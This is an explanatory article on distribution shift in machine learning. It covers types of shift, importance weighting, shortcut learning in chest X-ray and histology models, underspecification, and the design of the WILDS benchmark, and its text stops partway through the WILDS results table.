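# Distribution shift and the WILDS benchmark: how models fail when deployment data differ from training data

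## What distribution shift is

A laboratory trains a model to recognise tumour tissue in microscope images from a few hospitals, and the model does well on new images from those hospitals. Another hospital then adopts the model, but it stains its tissue a little differently and uses a different make of scanner. The model makes many more mistakes there, although the tumours are the same.

Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on follow a different probability distribution from the data it was trained on. The difference can come from place, time, equipment or people's behaviour. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) calls the same problem dataset shift, and gives the example of a spam filter that takes a few years to build, by which time the spam has changed.

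### The assumption behind standard training

Distribution shift occurs when a model's training data and the data it is later used on come from different distributions. Each example pairs an input $x$, such as an image or a patient's record, with a label $y$, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". The training examples come from a joint distribution $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$, which describes how often each combination of input and label occurs. The later data come from a different distribution, $P_{\text{test}}(x,y)$, where "test" conventionally covers deployment as well as formal testing.

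A model $f$ turns an input into a prediction, and a loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ measures how bad that prediction is: in the simplest case, 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. What matters to a user is the risk, the average loss in use:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{test}}}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

Nobody can compute this in advance, because the deployment data do not exist yet or have no labels. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), instead picks the model with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

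$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the family of models being considered, such as all parameter settings of one neural network. As $n$ grows, the average loss for any given model approaches its expected loss under $P_{\text{train}}$. This expected loss equals the risk if deployment data come from the same distribution as the training data, but otherwise the two need not be equal.

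Developers usually test a model by setting aside a random part of their data, training on the rest and testing on the part set aside. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it does not test whether deployment data also come from $P_{\text{train}}$. Both parts come from that distribution, so a good score is evidence only about performance on more data from it, which researchers call in-distribution (ID) performance. To learn about out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, they need data from somewhere else, such as a different hospital.

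### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution factorises in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

Both are always true as mathematics. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays put.

Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same ("covariate" is the statisticians' word for an input). Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' volume, gives the example of predicting lung cancer five years ahead from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk for someone who keeps smoking a given amount.

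Label shift is the reverse case, in which $P(y)$ changes but $P(x \mid y)$ does not. In *Lecture 13* of a course on machine learning for healthcare, Sontag gives the example of a diagnostic test when a disease becomes more or less common. The disease produces the same symptoms as before, but a different share of the people tested have it.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, $P(y \mid x)$, while the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, stays the same. For example, in 1997 the fasting glucose threshold for diagnosing diabetes fell from 140 to 126 milligrams per decilitre, so a patient with a reading of 130 now met the threshold. A model trained on older records would still classify that patient as not having diabetes, and nothing in its inputs would look unusual.

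Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tie these definitions to cause and effect. They use covariate shift only when the input causes the label, as smoking causes cancer, and label shift (which they call prior probability shift) only when the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. The causal direction matters in practice. When a disease becomes rarer, $P(x)$ changes, and so does $P(y \mid x)$, because any given symptom is now weaker evidence of the disease. Both factors of $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ therefore change, but in $P(y)P(x \mid y)$ only $P(y)$ changes, and there is a simple correction for that. When both factors change under both factorisations, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered the problem impossible to solve.

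Real shifts usually combine more than one type. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a model at the University of Michigan Hospital that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the hospital switched it off because it was raising false alarms. The pandemic had changed who the patients were, which is a change in $P(x)$. It had also made fever a weaker sign of bacterial sepsis, because more of the feverish patients had a virus instead. The tumour model is closest to covariate shift, since a pathologist would presumably label a given image the same way in any hospital. But if the new hospital also treats sicker patients, there is label shift as well.

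### One test at two clinics

Label shift can do harm even when a model is as accurate on each class as before. Suppose a model flags 90% of people who are ill (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who are healthy (its specificity). Both figures depend only on $P(x \mid y)$, so label shift doesn't change them. One clinic uses the model where 10% of people have the disease, and another uses it where 1% do.

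| Per 1,000 people | 10% ill | 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy and flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Positive results that are right | 50% | about 8% |

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the people tested are ill, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

Overall accuracy is 90% at both clinics, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The AUC (area under the curve), a common measure in medical research, doesn't reveal it either. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random ill person a higher score than a random healthy one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. The AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of people who are ill, so a model can keep the same AUC at a new clinic while eleven in every twelve of its alarms are false.

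A known change in prevalence is easy to correct. Storkey keeps the learned $P(x \mid y)$ and replaces the old $P(y)$ with the new one. In the example, the odds of illness before testing fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 99, and the odds after a positive result fall by the same factor of eleven, from 1 to 1 to 1 to 11. If the new prevalence is unknown, we can estimate it from unlabelled data. The model flags 18% of people at the first clinic and 10.8% at the second, and we can calculate the prevalence from those rates if we know the model's sensitivity and specificity. Both the correction and the estimate assume that $P(x \mid y)$ has stayed the same.

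### Data from several domains

Many datasets come from several distinct sources, and their curators know which example came from where. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, call each source a domain. A domain may be a hospital, a wildlife camera or a region of the world. Each domain $d$ has its own fixed distribution $P_d$, and the training and test distributions are mixtures of these with different weights $q_d$:

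$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

Only the domain weights then differ between training and test. In domain generalization, the test domains are absent from training, so $q_d^{\text{train}} = 0$ wherever $q_d^{\text{test}} > 0$. The tumour model in its new hospital is an example. The aim is usually a low average error on the new domains, and success depends on how much they resemble the training domains.

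In subpopulation shift, every test domain is present in the training data, but the proportions differ. Average accuracy can then hide poor performance on a small group. Koh and colleagues describe a model that identifies land use from satellite images and is right for 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. If 90% of test images came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, average accuracy would be 53%, close to the figure for the Americas alone. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst, which here is 32.8%. If accuracy within each group stays the same, average accuracy cannot fall below this figure, whatever the proportions of the groups.

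The two settings are not always clearly separate. For example, a hospital might supply too few training images for a model to learn much from. The satellite data combine both settings, because the test images come from later years than the training images but cover the same regions.

### Importance weighting and its limits

Covariate shift does not harm a model that has learned $P(y \mid x)$ correctly everywhere. As Storkey points out, one person's risk of lung cancer does not depend on how many other people smoke, so a correct model predicts each person's risk correctly both before and after a smoking ban. Some real shifts are also mild. Koh and colleagues left several datasets out of WILDS because the shifts caused no appreciable drop in performance, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places.

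The trouble starts when the family $\mathcal{F}$ is too simple to be right everywhere. Fit a straight line to points that lie on a curve, and the best line depends on where most of the points are. If the deployment inputs lie at one end of the curve, the line that ERM chooses for the whole of it may be poor there. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each training example in proportion to how much more common its input is in deployment:

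$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Since $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in both distributions, multiplying and dividing by $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ inside the risk gives

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{train}}}\left[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

So a weighted average over the training data estimates the loss in deployment, and minimising that average trains a model for deployment. Suppose 80% of the training patients are under 60, against 40% at the new clinic. Younger patients get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and older ones 0.6/0.2 = 3. If a model errs on 5% of younger patients and 15% of older ones, its unweighted average error on the training data is 7%. The weighted average is 11%, which matches the error rate at the new clinic. The calculation uses labels from the training data but only inputs from the new clinic.

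Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proved that with unlimited data this ratio is the best weight when the model family does not contain the true model. When the family does contain it, equal weights are best. With moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie between these two, and a common compromise is to use $w(x)^{\lambda}$ with $\lambda$ between 0 (plain ERM) and 1 (full weighting). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces this compromise to Shimodaira.

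Large weights make the estimate erratic. Suppose one type of patient makes up one in a thousand of the training records and half of the new clinic's patients. Each of those records gets a weight of 500, so in a training set of 10,000, about ten records account for half of the total weight. According to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), the theoretical guarantees for weighting require the average of $w(x)^2$ over the training distribution to be finite, and in practice it often is not.

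If a kind of input never occurs in training, weighting cannot correct for its absence. The weight's denominator, the input's probability in training, is zero, and there is no example to weight. For instance, reweighting the records of adults does not help a clinic that treats children. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) show in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the weighted loss equals the true risk for every model if the training data cover everything that can occur in deployment. If they do not, the weighted loss is too low for every model, because it omits what the missing cases would have added. In a toy problem with red and blue points spread over four squares, they trained on the left two squares and tested on all four. Weighting did well when the colour pattern on the left continued on the right, and failed completely when it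 did not. Their remedy needs a few labelled examples from the deployment distribution.

Lack of overlap is common in real data. One way to look for it is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Sontag reports that a classifier trained this way on wound-healing records separated 2013 patients from earlier ones with an AUC of 98%. When the two sets are that easy to tell apart, few of the old examples resemble the new ones, and those few would get very large weights. The tumour model has the same problem, because its new hospital may produce hardly any images like those in the training set.

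### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Covariate shift and label shift are both assumptions about what stays the same. Without any such assumption, no method is guaranteed to succeed. Suppose that none of the new hospital's images resembles anything in the training data, and that there are two possible cases with the same training data and the same new images, but with every label on the new images reversed in the second. A training method produces the same model in both cases, so if the model is right 80% of the time in the first, it is right 20% of the time in the second. Reversed labels are far-fetched, but ruling them out requires knowledge that the data do not contain.

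In the less extreme case of the two clinics, a rate of 10.8% positive results fits a prevalence of 1% and a model whose sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. It fits equally well a prevalence that is still 10% and a model whose sensitivity has dropped to 50% while its specificity has risen to about 94%. Tasche (2023) states more generally that many joint distributions of inputs and labels fit the same unlabelled inputs perfectly, so estimating the share of each class requires restricting which distributions to consider.

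Covariate shift alone does not guarantee that a learner can adapt to deployment data. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies learners that have labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data. It considers two further assumptions: that the training and deployment inputs are similar, and that some single model in the family does well on both distributions. It shows that no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift with only one of these assumptions. It also constructs pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where reweighting the training data greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other.

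These theorems concern worst-case guarantees, and a method may still work well on the shifts that occur in practice. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs gets larger. But they also found that in some settings most of it can be unlabelled data from the new site, which is usually much cheaper to collect than labelled data.

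### From survey statistics to AI safety

The subject began in statistics and economics. Storkey credits the economist James Heckman with the first solution, in 1974, to the related problem of sample selection bias, in which whether someone enters a sample depends on the outcome under study. Shimodaira named covariate shift in 2000, with sample surveys and designed experiments in mind. Machine-learning researchers took up the subject at a 2006 workshop, which led to the 2009 book. Researchers took longer to agree on terms. Moreno-Torres and colleagues listed half a dozen names for the same idea, and one published definition of covariate shift had $P(y \mid x)$ changing, although most people used the term for cases where it stays the same.

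In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) listed distribution shift among the research problems related to AI accidents. They were concerned that a model facing unfamiliar data may not only be less accurate but also wrongly treat its own performance as good. Some of them had seen this in speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings did very badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their mistakes. They warned that a medical model could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody sends the case to a doctor for review. They therefore wanted models to perform well often on new data and to recognise when they are performing badly.

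ERM does not provide such recognition by itself. The sum it minimises covers only training examples, so it puts no direct constraint on the model's output or confidence for inputs unlike any of them. The model can also be wrong on familiar inputs. At the clinic where 1% of people are ill, a model that learned from the other clinic would still put the chance of illness after a positive result at 50%, when the truth is about 8%. The usual repairs can also fail without anyone noticing. Amodei and colleagues object to the covariate shift assumption partly because nobody can test it without labels from deployment, and those labels are missing.

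The danger of a distribution shift depends less on its size than on which features have changed, whether safety relies on them, and how robust the system is to the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of catastrophic risks, makes this point about AI systems in general. It also discusses systems that act as well as predict, whose own actions can create situations that were absent from training.

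## How a classifier learns features that fail elsewhere

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in the wider population. The tumour model could learn one if most of its tumour images came from a hospital that used a darker stain. Under ERM, using the dark stain to predict the label lowers the training loss, just as using a real sign of cancer does. Researchers call reliance on such features shortcut learning.

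### Cell shape and stain colour

Suppose a model uses only two features, each of which indicates either "tumour" or "no tumour". Cell shape indicates the correct label in 90% of images at every hospital. Stain colour is correct in 97% of images at the training hospitals but only 50% at a new one. Half of all images show a tumour, and the two features' errors are independent for a given label.

Let $s$ be $+1$ if shape points to a tumour and $-1$ if it does not, and let $c$ be the same for colour. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a tumour at the training hospitals are a sum of two terms:

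$$\log\frac{P(\text{tumour} \mid s,c)}{P(\text{no tumour} \mid s,c)} = s\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} + c\log\frac{0.97}{0.03} \approx 2.2\,s + 3.5\,c$$

The best rule predicts a tumour when this sum is positive. Because 3.5 is larger than 2.2, colour determines the prediction whenever the two features disagree, and shape affects only the model's confidence.

| Per 1,000 images | Training hospitals | New hospital |
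|---|---|---|
| Both features right | 873 | 450 |
| Only colour right | 97 | 50 |
| Only shape right | 27 | 450 |
| Both features wrong | 3 | 50 |
| Accuracy if the model follows colour | 97% | 50% |
| Accuracy if the model follows shape | 90% | 90% |

At the training hospitals, a model that used shape would make 70 more mistakes per 1,000 images than one that used colour. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises average training error, so it selects the model that uses colour. That model is 97% accurate on held-out images from the same hospitals, so the test doesn't reveal the problem. At the new hospital its accuracy drops to 50%, while a model that used only shape would have stayed at 90%.

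Training in small steps leads to the same rule. If both weights start at zero, the first step raises each in proportion to how often its feature is right minus how often it is wrong, which is 0.80 for shape and 0.94 for colour. Colour has the larger weight from then on, and with enough data and steps the weights settle at 2.2 for shape and 3.5 for colour.

The model is also overconfident at the new hospital. When the features agree, it gives its answer a probability of 99.7%, but only 90% of those answers are right. When the features disagree, it gives its answer a probability of 78%, but only 10% are right. Overall, its average confidence is 89%, while its accuracy is 50%.

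Two changes to the example would make the best rule follow shape. The first is to make shape more reliable. If it were right 98% of the time, its log-odds would be 3.9, enough to outweigh colour. Spurious features are therefore most dangerous when the real signs of disease are faint or hard to learn. The second is to make the training data more varied. If more than about 15% of the training images came from hospitals like the new one, colour would be right less than 90% of the time overall. More images from the original hospitals would not help, because colour would still be right in 97% of them.

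### Why a few hospitals are not enough

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) explain in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* how a spurious feature can arise by chance with few training domains. They sort input features by whether these vary between domains and whether they predict the label across all domains.

| Kind of feature | Varies between domains | Predicts the label across all domains | Tissue images | Wildlife photographs |
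|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | No | Yes | Cell shape | The animal itself |
| Noise | No | No | Orientation of the tissue | Direction the animal faces |
| Robust domain-dependent | Yes | Yes | Signs of cancer stage | Habitat |
| Spurious domain-dependent | Yes | No | Stain colour | Two trees in the background or three |

Habitat is a useful clue even though it differs from camera to camera. A wild African elephant is very unlikely to turn up in a Guatemalan forest, and the background can be enough to identify an animal that is blurred. A model that ignored everything that varies between domains would lose this information.

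Stain colour can be linked with tumours across three hospitals by chance, even though it has no link with them across all hospitals. Gao and colleagues call this the finite-domain effect. In the WILDS tumour data, nearly half of the patients at one training hospital have later-stage cancer, while most patients at the other two have an earlier stage. An irrelevant property with two equally likely values, such as a lighter or darker stain, has a one in four chance of separating the first hospital from the other two. Among twenty such properties, about five will do so on average. With ten hospitals, the chance that a property separates the first from the rest is one in 512, so probably none of the twenty would. These chances don't depend on the number of images per hospital.

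They analyse it in a linear model where the label is a number. Each hospital $d$ has two lists of attributes, one robust ($r_d$) and one spurious, whose entries come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. Images show the attributes of their hospital with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The label is a sum of the object features and the robust attributes, with weights $a$ and $b$, plus a random error $e$:

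$$y = a \cdot x_{\text{obj}} + b \cdot r_d + e$$

The spurious attributes are missing from this formula, so an ideal model gives them no weight. But training data from $D$ hospitals contain only $D$ different pairs of lists. If $D$ is smaller than $p_{\text{dom}}$, the total number of entries in the two lists, the problem is like having fewer equations than unknowns. A model can use an image's spurious features to identify which training hospital it resembles, then predict the label from what it learned about that hospital. This works on the training hospitals but fails on others.

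For ordinary least squares with unlimited images from each hospital, Gao and colleagues prove that the expected extra error on new hospitals, compared with the best possible linear model, is at least

$$\tau^2\,\lVert b\rVert^2\,\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\left(1-\frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right), \qquad \gamma^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Only adding hospitals lowers this bound, and it does so slowly. With the 505 attributes used in the paper's simulations, the factor in brackets is 0.90 for 50 hospitals and 0.50 for 250.

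Real images are not linear or normally distributed, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many hospitals a tumour model needs. But a tumour model can probably also fail at a hospital that isn't unusual, since the error arises in the linear model even when the new hospital comes from the same population as the training hospitals. As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose randomising the spurious features during training, which leaves fewer attributes to learn.

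### Recognising where an image came from

Shortcuts of this kind depend on visible traces of an image's source, and medical images contain many. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network in Indiana. A neural network they trained to identify the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of test images from NIH and from Mount Sinai. Technicians put a metal token in the picture to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between sites. The network did not need the tokens, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

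A single hospital can contain several domains too. At Mount Sinai, a network perfectly distinguished portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one make stored its images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was present in 41% of the ward images and 33% of the emergency department images, so a model could use the make of scanner as evidence of disease.

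Microscope slides carry similar traces of the hospital they came from. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection to which many hospitals contributed. For six kinds of cancer, their networks recognised the contributing site with an average AUC between 96.4% and 99.8%. Most of the information must come from the images rather than from differences between the hospitals' patients, because a network given only the patients' clinical characteristics reached an average AUC of 62%. Standard methods for evening out stain colours reduced the AUC only modestly, and it stayed above 85% for every cancer.

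Training on a medical task does not remove these traces. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) compared two networks of the same design on slides from more than 140 institutions in the same collection. Features from a network trained on non-medical images identified the institution with 70% accuracy, while features from one trained to classify cancers in the collection identified it with more than 86% accuracy.

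### Using the source to predict disease

Zech and colleagues found signs that their model, besides being able to recognise the hospital, used it to diagnose pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH together had an AUC of 93.1% on new images from the two combined, but only 80.5% on the Mount Sinai images alone and 73.3% on the NIH ones. The combined AUC is higher because it includes comparisons between images from different hospitals. More than nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the other images came from NIH, so a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC of 86.1%.

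At Indiana, where this knowledge is useless, the model's AUC was 81.5%, compared with 72.5% for a model trained on NIH alone and 75.6% for one trained on Mount Sinai alone. So pooling the hospitals' data apparently did no harm at Indiana, but it greatly inflated the internal test result.

To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and 5% of the patients overall had pneumonia.

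| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
| 9% | 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

The model's internal score rose as the hospital more strongly predicted the label, but its score at Indiana was highest when the hospital did not predict the label at all. The internal gains are clear, while the losses at Indiana are less certain because its data included only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error are up to about ten points either way.

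The same approach also works in reverse, by leaving the model unchanged and removing the link from the test data. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this with 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. Their model detected fractures with an AUC of 78%, while the same image features identified the scanner model with an AUC that rounds to 100%. The scanner was a confounder, meaning it was linked with both the image and the label, because patients with different fracture risks went to different scanners.

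They then paired each fracture in the test set with a fracture-free image from a similar patient. Matching on age and sex left the AUC almost unchanged at 76%. Also matching on weight, pain and recent falls lowered it to 67%. When they added hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order, it fell to 52%, no better than guessing. The model had apparently learned which patients tend to have fractures and where the hospital X-rays them, but little or nothing about what a fracture looks like.

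This was a weak model, though. It used fixed image features from a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced them to ten numbers per image, and had only 572 images with fractures in its training set. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same check on a stronger hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, trained on detailed images cropped to the hip joint. Its AUC was 99% before and after matching. The Australian data behind that model included fewer variables to match on, so the check was less strict, but the result fits the worked example. The best rule relies on the real signs of disease if they are clear enough and the model can detect them.

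Some of the COVID-19 models published in 2020 could predict their training labels without learning signs of the disease. Their developers took all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the collections predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this set-up with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and more than 100,000 negative images from NIH. Their models did well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

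DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem. The problem also remained when a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which is evidence against a change in the label's meaning as the cause. They then edited individual images. Putting the left-or-right marker from a positive image onto a negative one raised the model's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.9, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds.

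The harm to patients was probably small. The Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, reported DeGrave's view that doctors rarely, if ever, used these models clinically because they mostly relied on laboratory tests.

For tissue slides, the remedy can be as simple as a stricter split of the data. Howard and colleagues compared ordinary cross-validation, where slides from one hospital can appear in both training and test data, with a version that keeps each hospital's slides together. Of 56 characteristics that their models could predict under the ordinary split, 51 had a lower AUC under the stricter one, and 20 were no longer detectable. In breast cancer, the AUC for predicting a patient's genetic ancestry fell from 79.8% to 50.7%. The model had evidently learned to recognize the hospital, which is linked to ancestry because hospitals serve different populations.

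Performance fell by about seven points on average across the characteristics tested, but it mostly held up for those that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade and subtype. Some of the drops may also reflect real biology that happened to occur at only one hospital, which the stricter split would hide.

### Shortcuts that an outside test misses

A test at another hospital exposes a spurious feature only if the feature no longer predicts the label there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or back, about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If sex or beam direction is linked with COVID-19 in both places, a model can rely on it and still do well in the test at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that the disease itself accounted for only a minority of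 their models' performance, and for only part of the performance that remained at new hospitals.

Zech and colleagues describe a problem that could arise at any hospital. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, because a tube is the treatment. A model that detects tubes could do well on past records from every hospital, yet miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has not had a tube inserted. Detecting this failure requires testing the model on untreated patients.

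These experiments are all several years old and used convolutional networks, then the usual design for medical images. They show that the mechanism is real, but not how often current models take the same shortcuts. Later work suggests that careful data collection matters a good deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each respond to one image property to test whether that property alone could separate positive from negative COVID-19 images. Sharpness and contrast were each enough in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still lists shortcut learning as a major reason for the shortage of clinically usable X-ray models early in the pandemic. It adds that the problem is not limited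 to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that more data do not necessarily solve it. The pipeline is software that checks a dataset for such problems before anyone trains on it.

### Underspecification

In the shape-and-colour example, the rule that follows colour is the best one for the training hospitals, so every well-trained model fails in the same way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure and argue that models can also fail because of underspecification, which means that many models do equally well on data like the training data but differ widely elsewhere. If shape were also right 97% of the time at every hospital, a model that follows shape and a model that follows colour would both score 97% at the training hospitals. At the new hospital, the shape model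 would still score 97%, but the colour model would score 50%. The model a developer ends up with can depend on accidents such as the random numbers that set a network's initial weights.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is now the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can determine only this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 4$ gives a growth rate of 0.25 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.35$ with $D = 10$. But the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once and the second with about 36%. A forecaster could not tell from the early data which peak to expect, however closely the model fit them.

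To look for the same thing in neural networks, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on altered ones. A larger network, pretrained on far more data, was much more accurate on altered images, but its copies also varied more on those images than on ordinary ones.

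The copies lost 56 points on average to pixelation, and the differences between them were small by comparison. Underspecification explains those differences, but not most of the loss, which was common to all the copies.

Medical models showed a similar pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease, again identical except for random initial weights in the final stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the fifth. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the COVID-19 researchers audited hundreds of models because the same training instructions can produce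 a range of models.

Text models can differ in which stereotypes they absorb. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 models to judge how similar two sentences are, and all matched human ratings about equally well. They checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the random seeds.

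On the real-world shifts in WILDS, the effect seems to be weaker. Koh and colleagues found that on most of their datasets, OOD results varied only slightly more between training runs than ID results did, although results on the tumour data were unstable. This is possibly because every WILDS dataset has several training domains, which can help distinguish features that would predict equally well in a single domain. The kind of shift also matters. When D'Amour and colleagues tested their 50 classifiers on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, a more natural change than pixelation, the standard deviation was only about twice that on comparable ordinary photographs.

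## How WILDS was built and what it measured

Before 2021, researchers typically tested for distribution shift by altering a standard dataset, as with the pixelated photographs in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment. WILDS instead collects shifts that ecologists, pathologists, plant scientists and others had already encountered in their work. Koh and colleagues chose and adapted its ten datasets with such specialists, and presented the benchmark at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021.

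### Earlier tests

Many earlier tests alter images. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to photographs of everyday objects, and Colored MNIST changes the colours of handwritten digits. Other tests split unaltered images in a contrived way, for example by training a model on clothes photographed from one angle and testing it on clothes photographed from other angles. Still others combine datasets that have little in common. In PACS, a model learns to recognise objects in cartoons and other stylised pictures and is then tested on photographs.

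Koh and colleagues consider these tests useful because they change one thing at a time. A researcher who replaces only the background of a photograph can measure how much a classifier relies on it. But success on an artificial shift may not carry over to a real one. Koh and colleagues cite studies in which models tolerated corrupted images but not a change of dataset. They also cite a study in which a method made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images. Datasets with real shifts existed, for example on product reviews and land cover, but they tended to be much smaller than modern datasets and were no longer widely used.

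A test can also use real photographs and still be unrealistic. Koh and colleagues therefore judge the realism of the data, the task and the split between training and test separately. Their example is a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime photographs and tested only on night-time ones. This split is unrealistic because anyone building such a detector would include night-time photographs in the training set. Training on a few hospitals and testing on another is realistic because developers do that in practice.

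### Three criteria

The first criterion for including a dataset was that a standard model must perform substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution.

The second was real-world relevance, which applied to the metric as well as the split. For example, conservationists care most about rare species, so a wildlife score should not depend mainly on common ones.

The third criterion, which Koh and colleagues call potential leverage, is that the training data must contain information a model could use to learn to handle the shift. Without it, a benchmark might be impossible to solve. Every WILDS dataset therefore has several training domains and a domain label for each example. A model trained on tissue images from three hospitals could in principle learn that stain colour varies between hospitals but the signs of a tumour do not.

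The data in WILDS do not depend on the model, so the benchmark leaves out shifts that a model causes itself. For example, a fraud detector changes how fraudsters behave, and a recommendation system changes what people click on.

### The ten datasets

Koh and colleagues used ERM to train a common neural network of the time on each dataset. Most of these networks had been pretrained on general data. Scores are percentages, except for PovertyMap, where they are correlations.

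| Dataset | Input | Label | Domain | Metric | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Wildlife photograph | Animal species | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue image | Tumour or no tumour | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
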